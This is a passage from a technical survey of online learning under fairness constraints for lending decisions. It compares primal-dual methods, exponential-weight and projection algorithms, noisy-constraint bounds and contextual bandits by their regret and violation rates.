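Only the difference λ₁ − λ₂ affects the classifier. In the four rounds above, λ₁ takes the values in the table, while λ₂ stays at zero until round 4 and then rises to 0.005. The net weight after round 4 is therefore 0.030.

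For the next parameters, LoTFair chooses the x that minimises

slope of f_t · (x − x_t) + (λ₁ − λ₂) g_t(x) + ‖x − x_t‖²/(2α).

The last term keeps x close to the current parameters. If g_t is linear, this update is the same as the gradient step above. Otherwise, LoTFair uses the whole constraint function from the last round, while the basic method uses only its gradient.

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

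1. The losses f_t and the constraint functions g_t are convex.
2. The slopes of the losses are at most G, and the gaps are at most M in size.
3. The parameters stay in a convex set in which no two points are further apart than R.
4. In every round, some rule has a gap of −ρ or lower and another has a gap of ρ or higher, for a fixed slack ρ > 0.
5. The slack ρ is larger than the drift v, which is the most that any rule's gap can change from one round to the next.

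The first theorem bounds the signed violation in either direction by

2M + (2GR/μ + R²/(2αμ) + M²)/(ρ − v).

The proof shows that the weights cannot keep growing. Suppose λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. The minimisation then favours parameters whose gap under the last constraint function is clearly negative, and assumption 4 guarantees that such parameters exist. The new constraint function differs from the last one by at most v, so the actual gap is also negative and λ₁ falls. The λ/μ argument then turns the limit on the weights into a limit on violation.

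With α = μ = T^(−1/3), the violation is of order T^(2/3). The second theorem bounds dynamic regret, measured against the best zero-gap rule of each round. With the same step sizes, this regret is of the order of the largest of

- T^(2/3)
- T^(1/3) times the total movement of those best rules
- T^(1/3) times the total change in the constraint functions.

The bound therefore guarantees sublinear regret only if both the movement and the change grow more slowly than T^(2/3). In the earlier run of A days, B days and balanced days, the constraint function changes by a fixed amount several times in every ten days, so the total change grows in proportion to T and the bound gives no guarantee.

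The constants matter too. Suppose that G = M = 1, R = 10 and ρ − v = 0.1. After a million rounds, the violation bound is about five million, but a gap of 1 in every round would total only one million. The bound drops below the trivial limit of 1 per round only after about 125 million rounds.

### Where the LoTFair theorems apply

The logistic score gap that Du and colleagues use for classification fails the first assumption, because the net weight λ₁ − λ₂ can have either sign, so the proof needs both g_t and −g_t to be convex. The third assumption also fails, because they let the classifier's parameters take any value. Their test on the Adult data is therefore evidence of how the algorithm behaves when the conditions of its theorems are not met.

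The lender can fix both problems by using the gap in mean linear scores and capping the size of the parameters, but it would then be controlling a poorer proxy for approvals.

The fifth assumption is harder to satisfy. All of Monday's creditworthy applicants might be in group A, and all of Tuesday's in group B. If Tuesday's constraint function is the exact reverse of Monday's, a rule with a gap of ρ on Monday has a gap of −ρ on Tuesday. The drift is then at least 2ρ, which violates the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where a long-term constraint prevents the most mistakes for a lender. It also doesn't cover applicants who arrive one at a time, because the weighted formula changes sign whenever a person from B follows one from A.

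Sampling noise can break the assumption even in a stable population. For example, a classifier might use a linear score based only on income, measured in standard deviations, when average incomes differ by 0.5 between the groups. The constraint function is then the classifier's weight times the day's measured difference in average income. With 50 applicants a day from each group, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 and changes by more than 0.5 from one day to the next about 8% of the time. A single change larger than the slack violates the assumption. Batches of several thousand people would satisfy it comfortably.

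LoTFair may still work when the assumption fails. In one of their electricity-market tests, Du and colleagues drew supply and demand at random in each round and noted that the assumption might not hold. The violation still grew sublinearly over 200 rounds, though the cost was slightly higher than with a method that had a relaxed limit in every round.

### Choosing the step sizes

The two-group example shows what the step size μ does. If each round is a large batch and the lender uses the best thresholds for the current λ, the gap is 0.125 − 4.5λ. Allowing λ to go below zero lets a single weight limit gaps in both directions. The sum of the gaps then equals λ/μ exactly, and λ settles at 0.028, so the sum settles at 0.028/μ.

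| μ | Rounds until the gap has shrunk by 90% | Total violation once λ settles | Typical fluctuation of λ with 100 applicants a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 510 | 28 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.8 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.012 |

The last column allows for chance differences between batches. A larger μ closes the gap sooner but makes λ more sensitive to noise. At μ = 0.1, λ typically differs from its target by more than 40%, which moves the thresholds and reduces utility somewhat.

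If μ is too large, for example 0.5, each correction overshoots by more than the last. After about a dozen rounds, the lender approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, and the favoured group alternates between A and B. The lender loses 0.025 per applicant on average, whereas the fair benchmark earns 0.089. Yet the signed total never exceeds 0.5, because the gaps of +1 and −1 cancel.

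A small α makes such swings less likely because the classifier then moves only part of the way towards the best rule for the current λ. Du and colleagues saw the same trade-off in another electricity-market test, where a larger μ reduced the violation but raised the average cost.

Theory determines the step sizes only up to a constant factor, typically as proportional to 1/√T or T^(−1/3). A lender that does not know T in advance can run the algorithm in blocks that double in length and reset the step sizes for each block, which increases the bounds by a constant factor.

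The best step size also depends on how much the population changes. Let V be the larger of the two totals in LoTFair's regret bound, which are the movement of the best rules and the change in the constraints. For known V, Du and colleagues propose α = μ = √(V/T), which gives regret of order √(VT) and violation of order T/V. The violation bound is useful only if V grows with T, because for constant V it is linear in T and guarantees nothing. For V = 4 and T = 10,000, regret is of order 200, but violation is of order 2,500. If nothing changes, V is zero, so the step sizes are zero and the classifier never learns.

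A lender can avoid this by replacing V with T^(1/3) whenever V is smaller. Regret and violation are then both of order T^(2/3) in calm periods, as with the standard step sizes.

Yi and colleagues give a method that does not require knowing in advance how much the benchmark will move, though it works only for a fixed constraint. They run several copies of their algorithm with different step sizes and average the copies' parameters, giving more weight to those with lower losses. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds. Over T rounds, regret is then of order √(T(1 + P)), where P is the total movement of the benchmark, and hard violation is of order √T.

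### Learning from earlier batches

A lender that opens in a new region may want a classifier that adapts after seeing only a few local cases. *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* proposes an algorithm for this called FFML. Each round brings a batch from a different source, such as another country. FFML learns initial parameters and an initial fairness weight from which a single update gives a good classifier for the new batch.

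FFML stores all past batches and applies the primal-dual updates at two levels:

1. For each stored batch, it starts from the shared parameters and weight and updates both once on a sample of that batch.
2. It tests the adapted parameters on other cases from the same batch.
3. It uses the losses and gaps from all these tests to update the shared parameters and weight.

Each round takes longer than the last because the algorithm goes back over all earlier batches. The proven bounds are of order log T for regret and √(T log T) for the signed violation, or about 9 and 300 for T = 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Regret is measured against the best fixed starting point, which also gets one update per batch.

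These bounds require the loss and the constraint to be smooth and strongly convex. The paper's constraint, an absolute gap minus a tolerance, has a kink where the gap is zero and is linear on either side, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The experiments use neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the network's weights.

The experiments used three datasets: Bank Marketing, split into 50 batches by date; Adult, split into 41 batches by country of origin; and Communities and Crime, which has crime figures for US communities, split into 43 batches by state. The table shows the ratio of the two groups' positive rates on the final batch, where 1 means parity, followed by accuracy.

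| Method | Bank | Adult | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.09, 52% | 0.05, 51% | 0.40, 51% |
| Meta-learning with the group label removed | 0.68, 54% | 0.54, 68% | 0.38, 49% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 0.36, 52% | 0.41, 52% | 0.48, 49% |
| Clipped and squared constraint | 0.81, 57% | 0.78, 48% | 0.70, 49% |
| FFML | 0.97, 53% | 0.91, 61% | 0.74, 60% |

FFML comes closest to parity on all three datasets. On Adult, it is almost seven percentage points less accurate than meta-learning without a fairness constraint. But the accuracies are low throughout. About three quarters of the people in the full Adult dataset earn less than $50,000, so a classifier that predicted this for everyone would be more accurate than any method in the table.

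The fixed penalty does badly, as the theorem of Mahdavi and colleagues would suggest. But on the Adult dataset it is also much less fair than a method with no fairness constraint, which the theorem does not explain. Poor tuning may be part of the reason.

FFML also adapts to labelled cases from the final batch before it is tested on the rest. Before using the adapted classifier in a region, a lender would need repayment outcomes for some of the new borrowers there.

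*Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor, FairDolce, which adapts only part of the model. One network separates each case into features that matter for the label and features specific to the current environment. A second network predicts the label using only the features that matter for it. In the paper's example, the cases are images of digits, and the environment is the angle of rotation.

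FairDolce has three dual variables. One enforces the fairness limit, and the other two enforce the separation:

- **Reconstruction.** The model must be able to rebuild a case from its own label-related features and the environment features of another case from the same environment.
- **Invariance.** The prediction must stay correct when the model swaps in features from a different environment.

Each weight follows the usual update, rising when its error exceeds a set margin and falling otherwise.

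The benchmark may change its feature extractor every round but must keep one classifier throughout. Regret against this benchmark is of order √(T(1 + P)), where T is the number of rounds and P is the benchmark's total movement. Hard violation is of order √T. For 10,000 rounds and P = 99, regret is of order 1,000. Zhao and colleagues report that FairDolce was more accurate and fairer than earlier methods on real datasets.

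For lending, the main weakness is the assumption that the link between features and labels stays the same in every environment. In a recession, applicants with the same income and credit history become less likely to repay, so the assumption fails. The published update also applies a single nonnegative weight to a signed gap, so it limits favouritism towards only one group. To limit favouritism towards either group, a lender would need a second weight, as in LoTFair, or the gap's absolute value.

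### Correcting the outputs of a deep network

All the methods so far apply the fairness weight to the classifier's parameters, which is why their convex theory doesn't cover a logistic classifier or a neural network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) applies the weight to the scores instead. The gap in mean scores is linear in the scores, no matter how complicated the network that produces them is.

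The fairness layer is a final step that replaces a batch of raw scores with the closest scores that satisfy the constraint. During training, gradients pass through this step, so the network learns to produce scores that remain accurate after the correction.

In small batches, an exact correction would be too strict, so Troxell and colleagues use a primal-dual rule there once the network is in use:

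1. Choose the new scores that minimise the total squared change plus λ × n × |gap|, where n is the batch size.
2. Update λ ← max(0, λ + η_t × n × (|gap| − ε)), where ε is the tolerance and the step size η_t shrinks like 1/√t.

Suppose five people apply from each group, with mean scores of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The first step lowers every score in A by λ and raises every score in B by λ, until the gap closes at λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.05, the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If ε is 0.05, the excess is 10 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.5, and λ rises by 0.5η_t.

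For demographic parity, the rule doesn't need repayment data, but it needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and each batch must include applicants from both groups.

Troxell and colleagues prove that the average absolute gap, weighted by batch size, is at most ε in the limit. They give no rate, but one follows from the λ/μ argument when raw scores lie between 0 and 1. The first step closes the gap completely once λ reaches 0.5, after which λ falls. Therefore λ never exceeds 0.5 + ηb, where η is the initial step size and b is the largest batch size. The total excess over the tolerance after T batches is then at most (0.5/η + b) × √T. For 10,000 batches of ten people and η = 0.1, this bound is 1,500, or 0.015 per applicant.

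Under this rule, gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel each other, but batches with a gap below ε can offset batches with a gap above it. The guarantee does not cover the gap in approval rates. It also does not cover the gap in pooled scores when the groups' shares change.

In tests on two sets of face photographs, networks trained with the layer were more accurate than networks trained normally and corrected afterwards. With one of the five network designs, the layer gave 91.8% accuracy rather than 88.8% for detecting smiles, and 80.8% rather than 76.5% for telling whether someone was over 30. Both methods met the fairness limits. Networks trained with a fixed penalty did too, but they were only about 50% accurate on smiles and 55% on age, because meeting such tight limits took weights so large that the penalty outweighed the classification loss.

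On small-business loan data, a network with a very large fixed penalty predicted the same outcome for every business. The layer outperformed correcting the scores afterwards by only 1.5% on average on this data, in terms of the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores rank defaulters above other borrowers.

The evidence for the small-batch rule comes mainly from 32 synthetic regression datasets. The fairness layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of them, depending on the batch sizes. With large batches, it did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets where the limits on predictions were tight. Troxell and colleagues suggest that training can get stuck when few outputs are permitted, in which case correcting the scores afterwards may work better.

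## Bounds when rounds are adversarial and violations cannot cancel

LoTFair's guarantees require slack and slowly changing constraints, and they allow a day that favours group B to offset a day that favours group A. A lender whose applicants change abruptly, or who is accountable for each day separately, needs a different algorithm. Since 2024, researchers have found several that limit hard violation without requiring slack or slow change.

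In their setting, the lender first fixes its parameters x_t. An adversary sees them and then chooses a convex loss f_t and a convex constraint function g_t. Both functions have slopes of at most G, and any two permitted parameter settings are at most R apart. Regret compares the lender with the best fixed rule that satisfies g_t ≤ 0 in every round, assuming at least one such rule exists. When g_t measures fairness, this best rule can be a poor classifier. If g_t is the absolute gap in mean linear scores minus a tolerance, it is convex and limits the gap in both directions, and a rule that gives everyone the same score always satisfies the constraint.

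The lender cannot avoid violations altogether, because it sees each constraint only after deciding. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, analyses a method that satisfies a single, unchanging constraint in every round with regret of order √T. The method must start from a rule that satisfies the constraint by a margin.

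### A weight that grows exponentially

Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, were the first to achieve regret and hard violation both close to √T without extra assumptions. According to their survey, Neely and Yu reached √T for both in 2017, but only under Slater's condition and with a bound that grows as the slack shrinks. Guo and colleagues dropped that condition in 2022 and obtained a violation of order T^(3/4), but their algorithm solves a full optimisation problem in every round.

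The 2024 algorithm computes two gradients and one projection per round. It keeps a running total Q of past violations and uses a constant a = 1/(2√T).

1. Play x_t and observe f_t and g_t.
2. Replace g_t with its positive part, and divide both functions by 2GR. The violation in any round is then at most 1/2.
3. Add the round's violation to Q.
4. Set the fairness weight to λ = a · e^(aQ).
5. Form a surrogate loss, which is the scaled loss plus λ times the scaled constraint, and take one gradient step on it. The step size is R/√(2S), where S is the sum of all squared surrogate slopes so far.
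6. If the new parameters fall outside the permitted range, move to the nearest permitted ones.

In the basic primal-dual method, the weight is proportional to the accumulated violation. Here it grows exponentially with that total. For T = 10,000, the weight is 0.005 at Q = 0, 0.06 at Q = 500, 0.74 at Q = 1,000 and 9 at Q = 1,500. The lender can almost ignore the constraint at first, but once the total is large, the method penalizes further violations heavily.

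The proof combines three facts about the final values of Q and λ and any benchmark u.

1. Because e^(aQ) is convex in Q, it rises in each round by at most λ times that round's violation.
2. The benchmark never violates the constraint, so its surrogate loss is just its scaled loss. Adding up the rounds gives e^(aQ) − 1 + regret ≤ regret on the surrogate losses, where "regret" on the left is in scaled units.
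3. Gradient descent with these step sizes has surrogate regret of at most √2 · R · √S. Each surrogate slope is at most (1 + λ)/(2R), since the weight never falls, which makes this regret at most √T + λ√T = √T + e^(aQ)/2.

Together they give

regret + e^(aQ)/2 ≤ √T + 1.

The exponential is positive, so regret is at most √T + 1. An unfair classifier can beat the benchmark by at most 1/2 per round in scaled units, so regret is at least −T/2. Therefore e^(aQ) is at most T + 2√T + 2, and Q is at most 2√T ln(T + 2√T + 2).

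The improvement over T^(3/4) comes from this last step. In the basic primal-dual proof, regret can be negative and of order T, and this term bounds the square of the weight, which gives a violation bound of T^(3/4). Here the same term bounds an exponential, so it adds only a logarithm.

In the original units, Sinha and Vaze bound regret by 2GR(√T + 1) and hard violation by 4GR√T · ln(4T + 2). After a million rounds, these bounds are about 2,000GR and 61,000GR. With G = 1, R = 10 and gaps of at most 1, the violation bound is 608,000, or 0.61 per round. It falls below the trivial limit of 1 per round after about 320,000 rounds. With the same G and R, LoTFair's bound takes about 125 million rounds to fall below that limit, although it limits only signed violation.

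If the losses are strongly convex, regret falls to order log T and violation stays near √T. If regret is also never negative, violation falls to order log T too. A lender then gains little from breaking the constraint. The general violation bound is larger mostly because it allows for unfair rules that are much more accurate than the benchmark.

### Accepting more regret for less violation

*Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) shows how to reduce violation by allowing more regret. With d parameters and a setting β between 0 and 1, regret is of order √(dT) + T^β and hard violation is of order dT^(1−β), up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2/3 and a million rounds, regret is on the order of 10,000 when d is small, and hard violation is on the order of 100d.

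They first solve a simpler problem in which the learner chooses among N fixed rules and adjusts only the probability of using each one. Regret is then of order √(T ln N) + T^β and violation of order T^(1−β) · ln N. To handle a continuous range of parameters, they replace the range with a fine grid and treat each grid point as a rule. A grid with spacing of about 1/T has roughly T^d points, so ln N is about d ln T, which explains the factor d in both bounds.

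The grid also makes the method impractical. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) point out in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* that its computation per round is of order T^d. For two parameters and a million rounds, that is 10¹² operations per round.

The version with N fixed rules takes little computation, and it can handle actual approval rates because its constraint is linear in the probabilities of using the rules. Suppose a lender has 100 candidate rules and penalizes each one by the amount its daily gap in approval rates exceeds the tolerance. The average penalty is at least as large as the excess gap of the mixture. For β = 2/3 and a million rounds, regret is of order 12,000 and violation is of order 460. Regret is measured against the best of the 100 rules that stay within the tolerance every day.

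Sinha and Vaze also give a gradient method for smooth functions, whose slopes change at a rate of at most L. Its regret is of order √(LT) + T^β and its violation is of order LT^(1−β). The square of a linear gap is smooth, but the absolute gap isn't. For β = 2/3 and a million rounds, the squares may add up to about 100. The absolute gaps may then add up to √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, which is ten times √T, so the method doesn't help a lender concerned with absolute gaps.

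### Projecting onto every constraint seen so far

The exponential-weight algorithm stores only the total violation, not which parameters violated which constraint. Vaze and Sinha (2025) use this information about individual constraints in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*. Their method keeps the set S_t of all parameters that satisfy every constraint up to round t. After each round, it takes a gradient step on the loss and moves to the nearest point in S_t.

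The usual proof for gradient descent still gives regret of order √T, because the benchmark lies in every S_t and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it. The violation in a round is at most G times the distance from x_t to the newly reduced set.

With one parameter, S_t is an interval. If x_t was in the old interval and lies a distance p outside the new one, the interval has shrunk by at least p. Its length starts at no more than R, so these distances add up to at most R, and the hard violation never exceeds GR, regardless of the number of rounds. Balasundaram and colleagues report that the exponential-weight algorithm can have a violation of order √T log T even with one parameter, so projection improves on it in this case.

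With more parameters, the total depends on the shapes of the sets. It stays constant for spheres and for boxes aligned with the axes. Vaze and Sinha had no useful bound for arbitrary shapes, so their method switches to the 2024 algorithm if the total grows too large. The switch guarantees √T log T in the worst case.

In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues proved that, with two parameters, projection alone has a violation of at most 4GR · T^(1/3). Many researchers had believed that no algorithm could keep regret at √T and get violation below √T. The proof tracks both the area and the perimeter of S_t.

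- The area shrinks by at least pw/2.
- The perimeter shrinks by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

If w is less than p, the perimeter shrinks by at least 0.6p. The initial perimeter is at most πR, so the distances in all such rounds total at most a fixed multiple of R. If w is larger, the perimeter may shrink very little, but the area shrinks more, and the product of the two reductions is at least a fixed multiple of p³. Because the initial area and perimeter are bounded, the total distance in these rounds is largest when the reductions are spread evenly over T rounds, which gives a total of order R · T^(1/3).

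For a million rounds, this bound is 400GR, compared with 61,000GR for the exponential weight. Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the true violation with two parameters is constant. Their next paper, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, July 2026), disproved this by showing that the violation can be of order T^((d−1)/(2d)).

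| Parameters d | Rate | Violation after 1,000,000 rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| 3 | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| 10 | T^0.45 | 501 |
| 100 | T^0.495 | 933 |

In the construction, the losses move the parameters to a point on the edge of the permitted set. The adversary then reveals a constraint that cuts off that point but none of the others it plans to use, and the losses move the parameters to the next point. With two parameters and a million rounds, the points lie on about 1,000 nested circles, roughly 32 to a circle. Ignoring constants, each cut causes a violation of about one thousandth, and the total is about 32. The result applies only to this projection method, and another algorithm might do better on the same sequence.

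The method's constraints never expire, which is a drawback for a lender. Suppose the score depends only on income, the daily gap must stay within 0.05, and average incomes usually differ by 0.5 standard deviations between the groups. The weight on income can then be as large as 0.1. If the difference is 1.0 on a single day, the weight can never exceed 0.05 again. The exponential-weight algorithm would add that day's violation to its total and could still use the larger weight afterwards.

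The projection also becomes slow to compute. Limiting the size of the parameters only requires rescaling them when they are too large. But if each day limits a linear gap in both directions, S_t has 2,000 linear inequalities after 1,000 days, and finding the nearest point means solving an optimisation problem with all of them.

### Classifiers with many parameters

The exponential-weight bounds do not contain the number of parameters d, so they apply unchanged to a linear classifier with thousands of features if G and R stay moderate. The newer geometric results depend heavily on d.

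Sarkar and Sinha proved in *A Geometric Approach to Constrained Online Learning* (2026) that the projection method's violation is of order √T for any fixed d. Their proof uses self-contracted paths, which never move away from any point they reach later. Repeated projection onto shrinking convex sets traces such a path, whose length is limited within a bounded region. The gradient steps between projections can add a length of order √T.

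The limit on the length is the problem. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) puts the dimension factor in such earlier analyses at order d^(d/2). For ten parameters, that factor is 100,000, and 100,000√T is less than T only after ten billion rounds.

They reduce the factor to √(d log(1 + d)), which is about 5 for ten parameters and 21 for a hundred. Their algorithm uses a chaser, a procedure that follows a shrinking set while moving as little as possible:

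1. After round t, the chaser proposes a point in S_t.
2. The algorithm accepts the point if the cumulative loss stays below a limit. This limit is the smallest cumulative loss, including a penalty for distance from the starting point, that any fixed point in S_t achieves.
3. Otherwise, it moves to the point that achieves this minimum and restarts the chaser there.
4. It plays the resulting point in the next round.

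The played point satisfies all earlier constraints but may break the new one. The violation is at most G times the distance to the next point in the sequence, so limiting the total movement also limits the total violation.

Regret and violation are then both of order √(d log(1 + d)) · √T. At a million rounds, log T is about 14, so ignoring constants, the older √T log T violation bound is smaller when a classifier has more than about 50 parameters. A different penalty removes the dimension factor from the √T term in the violation bound but multiplies regret by d log(1 + d) instead, which is about 460 for 100 parameters.

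For strongly convex losses, regret and violation are both of order log T, multiplied by a factor of up to d log(1 + d). A lender can make its loss strongly convex by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, though regret then includes the penalty. Each round requires computing the exact minimum over all past losses and constraints. Sarkar and Chakrabartty leave open whether a method that uses only projections or gradients can match their bounds.

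No known result rules out much lower violation for classifiers with few parameters. According to Balasundaram and colleagues, the best lower bound for all algorithms is √T for regret together with √d for violation. With d = 100 parameters and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √d is 10 and √T is 1,000. Sinha and Vaze's description of their 2024 bound as optimal up to a logarithmic factor therefore holds only when d is about as large as T.

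None of these theorems covers a neural network whose weights all change during the run. A lender could train a network on past data, then update only its final linear layer online. The exponential-weight bounds would then apply to the linear gap.

### Unknown horizons and constraints without slack

The 2024 algorithm requires T in advance, and its violation bound depends on T even early in the run. Ignoring logarithms, a lender that plans for a million rounds has a violation bound of order √1,000,000 = 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, whereas a bound based on the rounds completed so far would be of order √10,000 = 100.

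Sarkar and Sinha solve this with their anytime algorithm, which keeps violation close to √t after every round t. They replace the constant a with a value that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t. A smaller a would reduce the weight on past violations, so they also enlarge the running total Q just enough to keep aQ from falling. The algorithm never restarts, so it keeps what the lender learned in earlier rounds, which running in blocks of doubling length would discard.

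The extra logarithms make the anytime bound on violation much looser. After a million rounds, the bound is about 1.7 million GR, although no classifier can violate the constraint by more than GR per round, or one million GR in total. The bound becomes informative after about four million rounds, compared with about 1,150 for the 2024 algorithm. These figures compare only the proven bounds, and actual violations may be much closer.

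All these methods use the every-round benchmark. If the constraints are independent draws from one distribution, a learner can compete with the best rule that is fair on average. Without slack, however, the method of Castiglioni and colleagues only reached regret and violation of order T^(3/4). *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* achieves regret of order √T and signed violation of order √T log T for convex losses, also without slack. Ignoring constants, the violation bound after a million rounds falls from about 32,000 to 14,000. The losses may still be adversarial, and the algorithm doesn't require T in advance.

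The algorithm again uses an exponential weight, but the running total now adds signed constraint values, so it can fall as well as rise. Without slack, nothing in the problem forces the total back down. The algorithm therefore subtracts a correction in every round, which offsets the extra regret caused by large weights and adds only about √T log T to the violation. A slightly modified version handles adversarial constraints and limits hard violation at nearly the same rates.

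The theorem for random constraints uses a single constraint function, but parity needs one for each direction of the gap. Combining them into the absolute gap would not help, because a rule whose absolute gap averages zero must have no gap on any day, which is the same requirement as the every-round benchmark. A lender would need an extension of the theorem with a separate weight for each direction.

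### The rates side by side

For some complicated permitted sets, even one projection per round takes too much computation. *BAGEL* (2025) gives the example of flow polytopes, which describe the ways to route traffic through a network. According to its survey, methods that avoid projection have regret of order T^(3/4) and violation between T^(3/4) and T^(7/8). A lender that only limits the size of its weights does not need these methods.

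The last column gives the average violation per round after a million rounds. It leaves out constants, logarithms and dimension factors.

| Method | Regret | Violation | Main conditions | Work per round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | √T | T^(3/4), signed | fixed, known constraint | gradient step, projection | 0.032 |
| LoTFair | T^(2/3), dynamic | T^(2/3), signed | slack, slow change | small optimisation problem | 0.01 |
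| Neely and Yu | √T | √T | slack | optimisation problem | 0.001 |
| Guo and colleagues | √T | T^(3/4), hard | every-round benchmark | optimisation problem | 0.032 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | √T | √T log T, hard | every-round benchmark | gradient step, projection | 0.001 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2025, β = 2/3 | √(dT) + T^(2/3) | dT^(1/3), hard | every-round benchmark | order T^d | 0.0001 |
| Projection, one parameter | √T | constant, hard | every-round benchmark | projection onto all past constraints | 0.000001 |
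| Projection, two parameters | √T | T^(1/3), hard | every-round benchmark | projection onto all past constraints | 0.0001 |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty | √(d log d) · √T | √(d log d) · √T, hard | every-round benchmark | exact minimum over all past rounds | 0.001 |
| *Without Slater's Condition* | √T | √T log T, signed | random constraints, average benchmark | gradient step, projection | 0.001 |

The omitted factors can change the order. The 2024 algorithm's average is 0.014 with its logarithm included and 0.061GR with all constants included. For 100 parameters, the average for β = 2/3 rises from 0.0001 to 0.01.

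### When the daily gap is only an estimate

These algorithms assume that the lender learns exactly how much it violated the constraint, which is true if g_t is the gap among that day's applicants. But the lender may care about the gap in the wider population those applicants came from, and the day's sample gives only a noisy estimate of that gap.

*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* proves that no algorithm can then keep both regret and hard violation sublinear in general. In its example, the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and its loss falls as x rises. Two situations produce identical observations:

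- The limit is always x ≤ 0.5, but each measurement of the violation is off by θ in a random direction.
- The measurements are exact, but the limit itself moves each round to 0.5 − θ or 0.5 + θ at random.

A learner that always plays 0.5 has no regret in the first situation, but its hard violation grows by θ/2 per round on average in the second. Playing 0.5 − θ avoids all violation in the second situation but adds θ of regret per round in the first. The best compromise is 0.5 − θ/3, which adds θ/3 per round to regret in the first situation and, on average, to hard violation in the second. With θ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the larger of regret and hard violation is therefore at least 33, and it grows in proportion to T.

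Knowing that the noise is normally distributed with a given variance helps only slightly, because the larger of the two quantities must still grow at least like T · (log log T / log T)². Ignoring constant factors, this lower bound averages 0.036 per round after a million rounds and falls only to 0.021 after a billion.

The paper suggests limiting budget violation, the largest total violation over any stretch of consecutive rounds. If the constraint values alternate between −1 and +1 over T rounds, the final total is zero, the budget violation is 1 and the hard violation is T/2. Rounds within a stretch can still offset each other, but a lender cannot rely on negative values from early rounds to offset later violations, because the stretch may start after those early rounds.

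Its algorithm, LEDGER, keeps a running balance of observed violations and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative. It uses a weight that grows exponentially with the balance. Regret is of order √T, and budget violation is of order √(T log T), or about 3,800 after a million rounds. When noise is normally distributed, no algorithm with √T regret can avoid the logarithm.

LEDGER requires unbiased measurements, so it cannot use the absolute gap in a sample. Chance alone can make that gap positive even when the true gap is zero. A lender would instead have to keep a separate signed balance for each direction of the gap.

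### One forecaster for many lenders

The algorithms so far train one classifier for one lender with one constraint. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2026), in *Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, study a forecaster whose predictions serve many decision makers at once. For example, a credit bureau could publish forecasts for lenders with different profit margins and constraints. Each lender would use its own simple rule to turn the forecasts into decisions.

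If each lender chooses among k actions over T rounds, its regret is of order k√T, up to logarithmic factors, and its cumulative violation is of order k, regardless of T. With two actions, approve and reject, and a million rounds, regret is about 2,000 and cumulative violation is about 2, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The benchmark is a fixed action, which for a lender means approving everyone or rejecting everyone. Low regret against these two policies is a weak guarantee. But Bechavod and colleagues extend both bounds to many subsequences of rounds at once, each with its own benchmark action. The subsequences depend on context and may overlap. If there is one for each income band, the lender must do about as well in each band as the best action for that band, which is much closer to competing with a credit rule.

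Subsequences can also express a fairness requirement. Suppose a lender wants to wrongly reject at most 5% of each group's applicants. In each round, it counts 0.95 for rejecting someone who would have repaid and −0.05 for any other outcome. If group A's applicants form one subsequence and group B's form another, the bound applies to each group's total separately, so leniency towards group A cannot offset wrongful rejections in group B.

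## Case-by-case decisions when applicants come from a stable population

When applicants arrive one at a time, low regret against a rule that is fair in every round is a weak guarantee. If all applicants come from one stable population, the lender can aim instead for the best rule that is fair on average. In the earlier example, that rule misjudged 9% of applicants, compared with at least 38% for a rule that is fair in every round.

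### What random arrivals make possible

The impossibility proof of Mannor and colleagues does not apply when applicants arrive at random, because the lender can learn from early applicants what gap a rule will produce later. With random arrivals, the lender also gains nothing, on average, by changing its rule during the run. If it used a different rule for each of T applicants, a fixed rule that picks one of those T rules at random for every applicant would have the same expected reward and the same expected gap.

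*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares this kind of constraint, which limits the average, with a limit on each case. Limiting the average allows a stronger benchmark, but it requires independent arrivals and lets the learner exceed the limit in some cases. A limit on each case works for any sequence, but it requires a safe option every time. For a lender, that option is to reject, and a separate fairness limit for each applicant again leads to approving almost nobody.

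### Contextual bandits with knapsacks

Chzhen and colleagues (2023) model the problem as a contextual bandit with knapsacks. Each round has three steps:

1. An applicant arrives, and the lender sees their features, called the context.
2. The lender picks one action from a finite list, such as reject, small loan or large loan.
3. The lender sees the reward and the costs of that action only.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and costs between −1 and 1. The lender wants to maximize its total reward while keeping each total cost within its budget, the "knapsack". The feedback in step 3 suits lending because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan.

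The framework was originally designed for a learner with several resources, each with a fixed budget, rather than for fairness. Researchers added contexts in 2014. Agrawal, Devanur and Li trace this history in *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* (2015). Most later methods assume that budgets grow in proportion to T and that the learner can always choose an action that uses none of the budget. Chzhen and colleagues drop both assumptions.

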